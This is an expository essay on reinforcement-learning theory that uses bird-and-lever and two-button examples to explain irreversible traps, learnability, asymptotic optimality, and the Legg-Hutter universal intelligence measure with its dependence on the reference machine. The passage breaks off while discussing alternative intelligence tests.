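# Learning theory, civilisation-level traps and the definition of intelligence

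## What is the question, and what terms does it need?

Learning theory is the part of mathematics and computer science that studies how well an agent can do when it starts out ignorant of its situation. An agent is anything that has a goal, acts and observes what follows. It could be a program, an animal, a person or perhaps a whole society. The branch called reinforcement learning deals with agents whose actions affect what happens to them later. Theorists in this field typically describe a range of situations that an agent might face, then try to prove that some way of behaving works well in all of them. The proof usually relies on the agent having time to try things, see the results and correct itself.

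That reliance causes trouble wherever a mistake is permanent. An agent that learns what an act does only by performing it cannot learn that the act is fatal in time to avoid it. Yet humans seem able to avoid some disasters without experiencing them first. Governments have held large nuclear arsenals for decades without fighting the war that would show what those arsenals do to a civilisation. They also agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that thin the ozone layer, before the layer was gone. Trial and error at the level of the whole species cannot explain why humanity has survived so far, because the species has had only one trial.

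The puzzle in this form comes from a research agenda that Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician working on the theory of safe artificial intelligence, published in 2018, and from readers' comments on it. Kosoy wanted a mathematical theory of intelligence in general, with artificial systems as one case. She informally defines intelligence as an agent's ability to make choices that effectively promote its goals in an environment that it does not entirely know, and may never entirely know. In a later interview with Will Petillo, she described an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world around it and uses them to make long-term plans, and she counted humans and possible aliens as agents. Her programme tries to turn that description into a formal definition and work out what follows from it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) gives an overview of the programme's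 key problems, its insights up to that point and the directions still open.

In the 2018 agenda, Kosoy hoped to find a performance guarantee (a theorem stating how close an agent comes to the best possible result) strong and general enough to serve as a rigorous definition of intelligence. Permanent mistakes are an obstacle to this. A guardian who knows the dangers can protect a single learner, much as parents protect a child who explores everything within reach. But humanity as a whole had no parent, and although evolution supplied some inherited caution, the information behind that caution must have come from somewhere too. Kosoy tentatively suggested that people happen to live in a fairly forgiving world. A commenter objected that humans avoid such dangers by thinking, not just by learning, and that the principles of thinking carry over to new cases better than learning theory can prove.

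Whether these two people disagreed about the world or about the word "learning" is hard to tell until the terms are fixed.

### A bird and two levers

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* is a tutorial that leads up to infra-Bayesianism, Kosoy's framework for agents in worlds too complicated for them to simulate. It explains the classical terms through a bird that steps on levers to get seeds. The version here uses two levers and round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

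The left lever gives the bird seeds half the time, at random. The right lever gives seeds every time if the bird has landed on a generous feeder, and never if it has landed on a stingy one. The bird can't see the mechanism, and it can't learn anything about the right lever from the left one.

An *environment* is a rule giving the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. Each of the two feeders is an unusually simple environment, because the past doesn't affect what its levers do. The definition also covers environments where the past matters, such as the tutorial's example of a lever that gives seeds half the time if the bird used it last and every time otherwise. *Reward* is a number attached to each step, here 1 for seeds and 0 for none. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does after each possible history of actions and observations.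 Two examples are "always step left" and "step right once, stay there if seeds come, and otherwise go left for good" (the testing policy, for short).

Seeds today matter more to a bird than seeds next month, since it may starve or meet a cat in between. Theorists express this with a *discount factor* γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives n steps from now counts γⁿ times as much as the same reward now. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the value of a policy π in an environment μ is

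V(π, μ, γ) = (1 − γ) × the expected value of (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

The factor (1 − γ) in front keeps the value between 0, for a bird that never eats, and 1, for a bird that eats at every step. The number 1/(1 − γ) is the agent's *horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead it cares about. A hungry bird with γ = 0.8 looks about five steps ahead, and a patient one with γ = 0.99 about a hundred.

*Regret* is the expected value an agent loses compared with the best policy for an environment known from the start:

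Regret(π, μ, γ) = (the highest V that any policy reaches in μ) − V(π, μ, γ).

On the generous feeder, the best policy is to step right every time, for a value of 1. A bird that always steps left gets 0.5 there, so its regret is 0.5, whatever its horizon. The testing policy has no regret there. On the stingy feeder, the best policy is to step left every time, for a value of 0.5. The testing policy wastes one step there, on which the left lever would have given half a portion on average, so its regret is 0.5 × (1 − γ). That is 0.1 for the hungry bird and 0.005 for the patient bird.

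A bird that does not know which feeder it is on has to weigh these losses against each other. Its *prior* is the probability it gives each possible environment before observing anything. Suppose it gives the generous feeder one chance in ten. This tenth measures the bird's ignorance, whereas the one half at the left lever is a fact about the feeder, and the difference becomes important once mistakes can be permanent. Averaged over the prior, always stepping left has a regret of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The testing policy has an average regret of 0.9 × 0.5 × (1 − γ), which is 0.09 for the hungry bird and 0.0045 for the patient one.

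A policy is *Bayes-optimal* if it has the highest expected value on average over the prior, or equivalently the lowest average regret. The hungry bird's Bayes-optimal policy is therefore never to touch the right lever, and the patient bird's is to test it at once. The optimal policy changes from the first to the second at γ = 8/9, a horizon of nine steps. If the hungry bird is at a generous feeder, it will spend its life getting half the seeds it could have had and never find out, but its policy is still Bayes-optimal.

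### Learnable classes and traps

Many people would hesitate to call that bird a success, which is one reason to want a different kind of guarantee. Under a *frequentist guarantee*, an agent performs well in each environment of a class, not only on average across them. Kosoy told Petillo that she wanted guarantees of this kind, along with a theory of how much data an agent needs to learn particular facts.

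No agent can promise zero regret in every environment of an interesting class, because finding out where one is takes time, and time costs something. The standard definition therefore looks at what happens as the horizon grows. A class H of environments is *learnable* if there is a family of policies, one policy π_γ for each discount factor, such that for every environment μ in H

Regret(π_γ, μ, γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

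*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, which assesses what theorists can prove in each framework, uses the same definition, as does the bird tutorial. The class containing only the generous feeder and the stingy feeder is learnable because the testing policy's regret is zero on one and 0.5 × (1 − γ) on the other.

The definition allows temporary blunders. An agent that wastes its first k steps, and can then carry on as though nothing had happened, loses at most k × (1 − γ) in value, which shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. A bird could therefore test the right-hand lever a thousand times and still count as having learned. But the guarantee must hold in every member of the class, and a loss that never stops does not shrink away like this.

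We add a third feeder, on which the first step on the right lever permanently jams the whole machine. The regrets are now as follows.

| Policy | Generous feeder | Stingy feeder | Jamming feeder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Test the right lever once | 0 | 0.5 × (1 − γ) | 0.5 |

On the jamming feeder, the testing policy never gets any seeds, although a value of 0.5 was attainable, and a longer horizon does not help. The right lever there is a *trap*, an action that permanently loses a substantial part of the attainable long-term value. If a bird cannot tell the jamming feeder from the generous one before it steps on the right lever, no policy suits both, so any class containing both feeders is not learnable.

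Learnability is a property of a class of environments, though, and a class that contains traps can still be learnable. The jamming feeder by itself forms a learnable class, because the policy "always left" is optimal there. The class becomes unlearnable only if it also contains an environment in which avoiding the right lever is a serious mistake, and the agent can't safely find out which of the two it is in. For any agent with a fixed horizon, how much of a trap something is also varies by degree. If the jam clears after fifty steps, the hungry bird has lost almost everything it cares about, while a bird with γ = 0.999 has lost about 5 per cent.

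Bayes-optimality and learnability conflict less than the hungry bird example suggests. Both tutorials state that if a countable class of environments is learnable, the Bayes-optimal policies for any prior that gives every environment in the class positive probability will learn it. Because the class is learnable, some family of policies has regret going to zero in each environment, so its average regret over the prior also goes to zero. The Bayes-optimal policies have an average regret at least as low. An environment with prior probability p contributes p times its own regret to that average, so its regret is at most the average divided by p, which also goes to zero. Once the bird is patient enough, it will test the lever even if it gives the generous feeder only a one-in-ten probability, but it will never do so if that probability is exactly zero.

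So an agent in a learnable class can use Bayesian reasoning and also get the frequentist guarantee. Outside such classes the guarantee doesn't hold, and theorists have no agreed replacement. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* calls the treatment of traps "a big open question" and names death as the most notable trap in the real world.

### Two senses of "learning"

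"Learning", in everyday use and in much reinforcement learning practice, means improving by trial and error. An agent does something, sees how it turns out, and then does it more or less often. In this sense of the word, the commenter's objection is plainly right, because nobody learned by trial and error that a full-scale nuclear war is a bad idea.

The agenda's side answered that "learning" meant only that the true environment is unknown at the start, with no assumption about what goes on inside the agent. Any method that does well under that condition counts. The formal definitions support this, because a policy is a rule from histories to actions and doesn't specify how the agent arrives at the action. Suppose a bird notices a wire running from the right lever to the latch that holds the seed tray, works out what would happen, and stays on the left. It has never tried the right lever,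 but it is still following a policy that does well on a feeder it had not seen before. That is learning in the broad sense, and it is obviously also thinking. In the interview with Petillo, Kosoy went further and endorsed the hypothesis that learning, as the building of a model of an unknown environment, captures most of what people mean by thinking. She considered recent developments in technology strong support for it. They may well be strong support where general competence is concerned, but machine-learning systems mostly acquire their skills through very large numbers of errors that do no lasting harm, so their success is weak evidence about dangers that nobody can safely try out.

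The commenter granted that the broad sense includes Bayesian reasoning, and limited the objection to the narrower family of methods guaranteed to perform near-optimally across a class. The disagreement seems to me to have some substance on this narrower point.

Proofs in this field tend to rely on trial and error, even though the definitions do not require it. A feeder whose levers have fixed chances is an example of a bandit, a term taken from the slot machine. To show that a class of bandits is learnable, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that usually chooses the action with the best average so far and tries the others less and less often. This works because no lever on a bandit can do lasting damage, whereas on the jamming feeder the agent would end up jamming the machine.

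There are therefore two questions, and answering one does not answer the other. The first is whether learning theory can describe the reasoning by which people recognise a trap they have never sprung. The second is what a definition of intelligence has to assume about the world to explain why such reasoning succeeds. Imagine a bird that hatches with a firm belief that right-hand levers jam, in a region where they all do. Learning theory can easily describe this bird as having a prior and behaving Bayes-optimally. That description does not explain why the prior fits the local feeders, and if someone moves the bird to a region of generous feeders, it loses half its food by following the same policy. Anyone who wants to call the bird intelligent, and not just lucky in where it hatched, has to say something about which feeders exist or how the bird came by its belief.

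## Why can no agent learn to do well in every environment?

A bird cannot learn to do well with both the feeder that jams and the generous one, because it cannot tell them apart before it steps on the right lever. In the 2018 discussion, the agenda's defenders reduced this problem to a single choice between two buttons on a panel. They used the example to argue that a theory of intelligence has to exclude some environments, and the proof is only a few lines long.

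### Two buttons

An agent must press one of two buttons, A or B, on its first step. In environment X, pressing A gives a reward of 1 at every step for ever, and pressing B gives a reward of 0 for ever. In environment Y, the rewards are swapped. The buttons look the same, and there is nothing else to examine. In the original version of this example, an agent that presses neither button within a minute also gets nothing for ever, so waiting doesn't help.

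Whatever the discount factor γ, the good button is worth (1 − γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1 and the bad button is worth 0. Let p be the probability that the agent presses A. The agent has seen nothing yet, so p is the same number in both environments. In X its value is p, although 1 was attainable, and in Y its value is 1 − p. Therefore

Regret in X = 1 − p,

Regret in Y = p.

The two regrets add up to 1, so the larger of them is at least 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin has a regret of 1/2 in both environments, and no agent has a better worst case. Since γ appears in neither formula, a longer horizon does not lower this bound. No family of policies brings regret towards zero in both X and Y, so no class that contains both is learnable.

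A confident prior does not solve this problem. An agent that gives X a probability of 0.99 will press A, for an average regret of only 0.01, but it loses everything if it is in Y. Even with more computing power, it could not check before its first step whether its confidence is justified.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a version in which the agent can go on choosing. It gets a reward of 1 each time it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, its reward is 0 from then on. A second environment swaps the two actions. The agent could learn which action is safe from a single safe step, but it has to take that step before it knows. Every algorithm therefore has a total loss that grows in proportion to the horizon in at least one of the two environments.

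X and Y are both computable, meaning that a program can calculate the probability of each next observation and reward to any desired accuracy. The class of all computable environments contains both, so it is not learnable either. This class is of special interest because it contains the real world if the universe is computable, perhaps given a source of random noise (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011, *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*). In that case, a guarantee for every environment in the class would hold in the real world, whatever else turned out to be true of physics.

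Experience does not remove the difficulty. Suppose an agent spends a thousand steps in an instructive environment before the panel appears. Again there are two versions of the environment, identical for the first thousand steps and opposite after that. Anything the agent sees before the panel appears is equally probable in both versions, so it cannot use its observations to tell them apart. Its regrets in the two versions add up to at least γ¹⁰⁰⁰, which approaches 1 as the horizon grows. With a horizon of 10,000 steps, the larger regret is at least 0.45. If every left-hand button so far was harmless, that helps the agent only if the class of environments excludes the version in which the next left-hand button is the bad one. David Hume's problem of induction has much the same form, since past regularities never logically exclude a world in which they stop.

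### What exactly is a trap?

Kosoy makes the earlier definition of a trap exact for Markov decision processes, which are environments where what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action. Let V(s, γ) be the highest value an agent can get starting from state s, and Q(s, a, γ) the highest value it can get from s if it takes action a first. With finitely many states and actions, both approach limits as γ approaches 1. If V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a) are those limits, then action a is a trap in state s when

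Q⁰(s, a) < V⁰(s).

In other words, even an agent with unlimited patience that acts perfectly afterwards can't make up for having taken a. In environment X, Q⁰ is 1 for button A and 0 for button B, so pressing B is a trap. Every state has at least one action that is not a trap, because the best available action always reaches V⁰.

This definition requires lost value as well as irreversibility. In environment X, pressing button A is as irreversible as pressing button B. The commenter in the 2018 discussion took a trap to be a set of states with no way out, and pointed out that by the second law of thermodynamics nothing gets from a high-entropy state back to a low-entropy one. Striking a match would then be a trap, whereas under Kosoy's definition it is one only if it leaves the agent worse off in the long run.

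The second law also causes a problem for the exact definition. Suppose the reward is 1 per step for N steps, after which the universe runs down and the reward is 0 whatever anyone does. An agent that lasts until the end gets a value of 1 − γᴺ, and an agent that destroys everything immediately gets 0. For any fixed N, 1 − γᴺ goes to zero as γ approaches 1. So V⁰ is zero, Q⁰ is zero for every action, and no action counts as a trap, even destroying everything immediately. This happens because, in the limit, the N steps before the end carry no weight compared with the infinite period after it, which the agent can't affect.

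The natural repair is to fix γ and look at the difference V(s, γ) − Q(s, a, γ). If N is a million steps, an agent with a horizon of 10,000 steps loses practically everything it could have had by being destroyed immediately. For an agent with a horizon of 100 million steps, the loss is about 1 per cent, because most of the weight falls on times when there is nothing left to gain. As with the jam that clears after fifty steps, being a trap is then a matter of degree, and someone has to choose how large a loss counts as substantial. The agenda's side accepted this. It compared the problem to the study of running times in computer science, where researchers usually start with how an algorithm behaves as its input grows without limit, even though they eventually want to run it on inputs of a particular size.

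The limit can also hide damage that is very long but not permanent. If the bad button instead blocks all reward for k steps and then gives a reward of 1 per step for ever, as the good button does, neither button is a trap for any particular k. The class of all such panels, with every k and either button as the bad one, is learnable because the definition requires only that regret vanish in each panel separately. Yet an agent with a horizon of a hundred steps will have an expected regret of almost 1/2 or more on one of the two panels with k = 1,000. For any horizon, some panels have a k large enough to produce the same result. The guarantee that Kosoy proves therefore includes a number that measures roughly how many steps' worth of reward can be lost to a recoverable mistake, and the guarantee weakens as that number grows.

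A more awkward problem appears if the uncertainty is in the machine rather than in the agent's beliefs. Suppose there is only one environment, Z, in which a hidden mechanism tosses a fair coin and makes A the good button on heads and B the good button on tails. In Z each button is worth 1/2. Every policy therefore gets 1/2, so regret is always zero. Neither button is a trap, and the class containing only Z is learnable.

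An agent with a fifty-fifty prior over X and Y is in the same position as an agent that knows it is in Z. Whichever button it presses, it has an even chance of getting 1 for ever or 0 for ever. But the first agent has an average regret of 1/2 and the second has none, because regret is measured against the best policy for the true environment. In X, that policy presses A, but in Z no policy can do better than chance, because the definition of Z includes the coin toss but not its result.

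Whether there is a trap therefore depends on how one divides uncertainty between the agent's ignorance and chance in the world. The agenda's proponents raised this point against their own proposal. Any prior over environments can be combined into a single mixed environment, and a class with one environment is always learnable because the agent can follow the best policy for it. A theorist could eliminate every trap by redescribing the uncertainty like this, without making any agent safer.

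The division is not always obvious in real cases either. If a faulty warning system starts a nuclear war one night, we can attribute this to chance or to ignorance of a defect that a better inspection would have found. The choice affects the regret we assign to the people who relied on the system, but not how likely they are to die.

### Judging an agent from where it stands

There is a standard that agents can meet even on the two-button panel. Let the agent run, and at each time t compare the value it will get from then on with the best value still attainable from the situation it has reached. Lattimore and Hutter call a policy π *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class if, in every environment μ of the class,

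V*(μ, h_t) − V(π, μ, h_t) → 0 as t → ∞.

Here h_t is the history up to time t, and V* is the highest value any policy could get from that point. A policy is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if the average of these differences up to time t goes to zero as t grows. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes for ever, as long as the fraction of steps affected goes to zero.

Learnability also involves a limit, but that limit is over ever longer horizons and covers the agent's whole life from the first step. Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy afresh at every step, taking the past as given. An agent in X that presses B will get 0 for ever. From the second step onwards, no policy could do better, so the agent counts as optimal. Every policy is therefore asymptotically optimal in both X and Y. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves asymptotic optimality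 for agents in any finite class of environments, which includes the class made up of X and Y, even though no agent can keep its regret below 1/2 in both.

Lattimore and Hutter themselves remark that an agent which deliberately walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal once it is there, and that this seems unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with irreversible moves. The same leniency appears in some work on episodic learning, which divides an agent's life into episodes. Kosoy points out that one common measure of regret there takes earlier episodes as given, so an agent that ruins itself in one episode is not penalised for it in the next.

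Even this lenient standard is hard to meet across all computable environments. Lattimore and Hutter proved the first results, for deterministic environments, and *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) extended them to stochastic ones. In the last row of the table, a bounded horizon means that the agent does not plan further and further ahead as time passes.

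| Standard | Computable environments | Weight of future rewards | Does such a policy exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Deterministic | Any computable scheme | No, if the policy is deterministic |
| Weak | Deterministic | Any computable scheme | Not as a deterministic program |
| Weak | Deterministic | 1/(k(k + 1)) at step k | No deterministic policy, computable or not |
| Weak | Deterministic | γᵏ at step k | Yes, but not a computable one |
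| Strong | All, including random ones | Any with a bounded horizon | Yes, if the policy may randomise |

The obstacle behind the first row is a reward that the agent never finds. In one environment, going up gives a reward of 1/2 at every step and going down gives nothing. A strongly asymptotically optimal policy must eventually stop going down for long stretches, meaning stretches that cover a quarter of the weight the agent gives to its future. Suppose it never goes down for a long stretch after time T. A second environment gives the same rewards until T, but after that, once the agent has gone down for one long stretch, each further step down gives a reward of 1. A deterministic policy behaves identically in both environments, so it never reaches that reward. It gets at most 1/2 from then on, whereas going down throughout would have given it at least 3/4.

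The second row has a simpler proof. For any deterministic program, someone can write an environment that runs a copy of it and rewards only actions that differ from the copy's. In the third row, the agent's horizon grows in proportion to its age, so any exploration long enough to matter would take up a fixed share of its life.

With the usual γᵏ, this conflict goes away. Lattimore and Hutter's policy works from a list of all the environments in the class and normally acts as if the first one that fits its history is the true one. At step n, it starts a burst of random exploration with probability 1/n, lasting about log n steps. Randomness also makes the strong standard attainable. Cohen and colleagues explain that an agent that explores with probability 1/t at time t explores less and less often but never stops for good, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. Their own agent is more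 likely to explore when it expects to learn more by doing so.

### The cost of never giving up

An agent that never stops exploring is in danger wherever some experiments are fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a formal version of this in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning roughly that the agent's value does not keep coming arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1. Under that assumption, if a policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

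An event is accessible in this sense if situations of some recognisable type keep recurring in which a fixed course of action with a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability above some ε > 0. For weakly optimal agents, the conclusion is slightly weaker, namely that either the event happens or the opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

If the event is the agent's own destruction, then with probability 1 the agent either destroys itself or reaches a point where it no longer has recurring opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation.

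The proof depends on showing that an asymptotically optimal agent must endlessly repeat every computable course of action in every recognisable type of situation that keeps recurring. Suppose the agent gives up some course of action after n attempts. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the true one so far, but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt n + 1. An agent that never makes that attempt falls short in this environment every time the opportunity recurs, so it is not asymptotically optimal. If one of these courses of action carries a 1 per cent risk of destruction each time, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a hundred attempts and about a 1 in 23,000 chance of surviving a thousand.

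One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to try jumping, even if flight seemed unlikely.

"Incapacitated" is a broad term here. A country that scrapped its nuclear weapons and lost every means of rebuilding them would be incapacitated with respect to starting a nuclear war, and many people would welcome that. Cohen and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that an advanced agent in the real world could lose all means of destroying itself only by losing most of its other powers too, since even a pen gives a person the means. That is plausible for a single agent's destruction in general, but less so for one particular kind of catastrophe. The theorem also gives no time limit,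 so an agent could remain safe for a billion years before being destroyed or incapacitated. And it applies only to agents that must do well in every computable environment, including those where taking an apparently pointless risk for the thousandth time leads to lasting, very high reward.

A Bayes-optimal agent does not have to keep exploring. In an example from the same paper, a familiar action always pays 1/2, while another action pays nothing before some unknown step and 1 from that step onwards. The agent has a discount factor of γ = 0.9 and assigns a probability of one half to the possibility that the second action will never pay. Trying that action once at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will ever pay falls to 1 in 103, and another attempt would lower the expected value. The agent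 therefore stops exploring, which means it is not asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

Both sides of the 2018 discussion were also unhappy with optimality in time. The commenter doubted that any agent with this property could be both useful and reasonably likely to avoid very bad outcomes. The agenda's side agreed that optimality in time gives up most of the attainable value, and asked instead for regret that vanishes as the discount factor approaches 1. This stricter criterion penalises an agent for entering traps, but the two-button panel shows that no agent can meet it in every environment.

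### What the impossibility leaves open

The two-button proof applies only to classes of environments that contain both X and Y, and many classes that theorists study lack one of them. *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* shows that some classes have no policy whose average value converges to the optimum in every member, but that the class of ergodic Markov decision processes has one. In these environments the agent can get from any state to any other, so it can always undo its mistakes.

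The same paper also shows that, for any class of environments, a Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. On the two-button panel, however, every policy meets this standard, from always pressing A to always pressing B, because raising p improves the agent's value in X and lowers it by the same amount in Y.

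A learnable class can contain traps, as the jamming feeder showed, and it can have more than one member. If a lit lamp hangs above the good button in both X and Y, each environment still contains a trap, but a policy of pressing the button under the lamp has zero regret in both. The class becomes unlearnable again if it also includes an environment that looks just like X, with the lamp above A, but where B is the good button. The two-button argument gives no reason to exclude that environment.

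## Do existing definitions of intelligence explain why intelligence works?

No agent can do well in every environment, so a definition of intelligence might instead use an agent's average performance across all possible environments. An agent could then count as intelligent even if it failed badly in some of them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the best-known definition of this kind. It condenses dozens of earlier definitions into one phrase, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turns that phrase into a formula.

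### An average over all computable environments

The universal intelligence of a policy π, written Υ (upsilon), is

Υ(π) = the sum, over all computable environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

V(π, μ) is the value that policy π gets in environment μ. Instead of using a discount factor, Legg and Hutter require that the total reward in any environment never exceed 1, which is also true of suitably scaled discounted rewards. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. Each extra bit of program length halves the environment's weight.

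There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter chose weights that give higher scores to agents that use Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

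To apply the formula to the bird's three feeders, suppose the reference machine needs three bits to describe the generous feeder, three for the stingy one and five for the jamming one, which has an extra rule. Real programs would be much longer, but adding the same number of bits to all three would not change which policy scores best. For a patient bird with γ = 0.99, the feeders contribute these amounts to the score.

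| Feeder | Program | Weight | Value of "always left" | Value of testing the right lever once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Stingy | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| Jamming | 5 bits | 0.031 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | | | 0.141 | 0.187 |

The testing policy gets the higher score, although a bird that follows it starves at the jamming feeder. Suppose that another reference machine has a built-in command for jamming, so that it takes only three bits to specify the jamming feeder but five to specify the generous one. "Always left" still scores 0.141, but the testing policy drops to 0.093, so the ranking reverses even though the birds and feeders are the same.

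Because Υ is a weighted average of values, the policy that maximises it is the Bayes-optimal policy for a prior with these weights. This policy is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. At each step, AIXI weighs every computable environment by its simplicity and by how probable it makes the history so far, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across all possible futures. No program can do this exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter present AIXI as a theoretical upper limit.

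The measure captures the breadth that people associate with intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, would score very low because it can only play chess, and a simple learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward would score higher. The measure also counts irreversible failure, since V covers the agent's whole life and a jammed feeder lowers it permanently. But each failure counts only in proportion to the weight of the environment where it happens. If the shortest program for our world had 100 bits, an agent could gain or lose at most 2^(−100) there, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and AIXI could have the highest possible score and still fail completely in our world.

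Legg and Hutter knew that their measure separates intelligence from success. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Players who answer yes get the note, and players who answer no lose it. Any sensible player will be answering yes by the thirteenth note, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider the sensible player more intelligent, because intelligence for them depends on taking the actions one would expect to succeed.

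That is a fair way to judge a player who could not have known about the gun, but it means that a high score doesn't explain why a player survives. To explain success by intelligence, we also have to assume that such guns are rare in the actual world or usually come with some warning.

### What the weights assume

In the Legg-Hutter measure, the weights given to environments contain this kind of assumption. Critics had argued that the "no free lunch" theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. Roughly, the theorem is that all search methods do equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter correctly replied that the theorem does not apply because their average is not uniform. Learning from experience raises an agent's score in their measure because environments with regularities weigh more than environments without them.

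In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the idea of measuring performance across many environments but reject weighting those environments by simplicity. They find the word "simplicity" vague and know of no serious foundation for believing that simple environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. They point out that statistical learning theory justifies Occam's razor as a way to generalise well from limited data, without assuming that the truth is simple.

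Every prior must favour simplicity to some extent, which answers part of this objection. Only finitely many environments have programs below any given length, and the probabilities in a prior cannot add up to more than 1, so the probability of a single environment must shrink towards zero as the programs get longer. But the prior can still give any weights to the first million environments on the list, and those weights could easily determine whether a bird tests the lever.

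### The agent that never lifts its left arm

The weights also depend on the reference machine, as the example of the feeders showed. If one machine can imitate another using a c-bit program, switching between them changes K by at most c. Legg and Hutter admitted that a switch could still change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that the effect can be large.

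For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", one can build a prior that makes AIXI follow it. Start with an ordinary prior over all computable environments and add a punishing environment. The punishing environment behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. It gets a weight of 1/2, and the whole ordinary prior gets a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. The mixture is still a universal prior because it gives every computable environment some weight.

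As long as the agent obeys, both parts of this prior predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change the probability of 1/(1 + ε) that it gives the punishing environment. If it disobeys, it can expect a value of at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the agent sticks to the policy whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, even if some alternative would be worth nearly 1 under the ordinary prior. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. If an agent is rewarded for predicting a sequence of bits, such a prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than random guessing.

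The same construction undermines the score. For any fixed version of the measure, some version of AIXI with a different reference machine scores almost the minimum. For any fixed AIXI, some version of the measure gives it almost 0 and gives other policies almost 1. And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a version of the measure on which no policy beats it by more than a tiny margin. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of reference machine.

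The harm is more limited in pure prediction, where a different machine adds at most a fixed number of errors. A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so its observations eventually correct a bad prior, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. AIXI learns to predict the value of its own course of action, but not necessarily the value of the actions it avoids.

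A common proposal for ruling out such machines as unnatural may not exclude them. It accepts only machines that an ordinary machine can imitate with a short program, and that can imitate the ordinary machine with a short program in return. The dogmatic machine needs only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to imitate the ordinary one, or about seven bits for ε = 0.01, and a program for the reverse direction can also be short if the policy is simple. The proposal also does not specify which machine counts as ordinary. Leike and Hutter report that an earlier attempt to define natural machines mathematically, by how easily machines simulate one another, failed because the distribution it required does not exist.

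Less contrived priors can also have this effect. Kosoy's example of "Bayesian paranoia" is an agent that thinks lifting its left arm might well send it to hell, meaning a reward of 0 for ever. This hypothesis is fairly simple, so a simplicity prior may give it a fair amount of weight. Suppose a life with the arm down is worth 0.90 and a life with free use of both arms is worth 0.95. The agent will then keep its arm down if it gives the hell hypothesis a probability above about 5 per cent. Since it never lifts the arm, it never gets evidence about the hypothesis, and the probability doesn't change.

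The hypotheses that lifting the arm leads to hell and that keeping it down leads to hell are equally simple, so at first they cancel out. But after one step with its arm down and no punishment, the agent can rule out the hypothesis that keeping it down leads to hell immediately, while it still has no evidence against the hypothesis that lifting it does. Versions in which the punishment for keeping it down comes later survive, but each has to specify a date, which makes it longer and so less probable. Experience therefore tends to strengthen whatever habit the agent started with.

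Economists would call the arm example an identification problem, which Dominitz and Manski describe as a problem of inference that does not diminish as the sample grows. Their examples include medical trials, where nobody can observe how the patients who received one treatment would have done on the other. A larger trial of the same kind would not reveal this, just as a thousand more days with the arm down would not help the agent. Dominitz and Manski see only two remedies, a different kind of data or an assumption. The agent might watch somebody else lift an arm, or it might assume that arms work alike.

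We can call the agent paranoid only if we assume that lifting the arm is harmless. If lifting it did lead to hell, the same reasoning would be prudent.

### Two other ways of measuring intelligence

Some researchers have tried to improve on the Legg-Hutter measure by choosing the environments more carefully. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) wanted a practical test that would work for a person, an ape or a machine. They point out that the simplest environments, those with programs of up to four bits, would carry about 95 per cent of the weight in the original average. In many of these the reward is the same whatever the agent does, so those environments cannot distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

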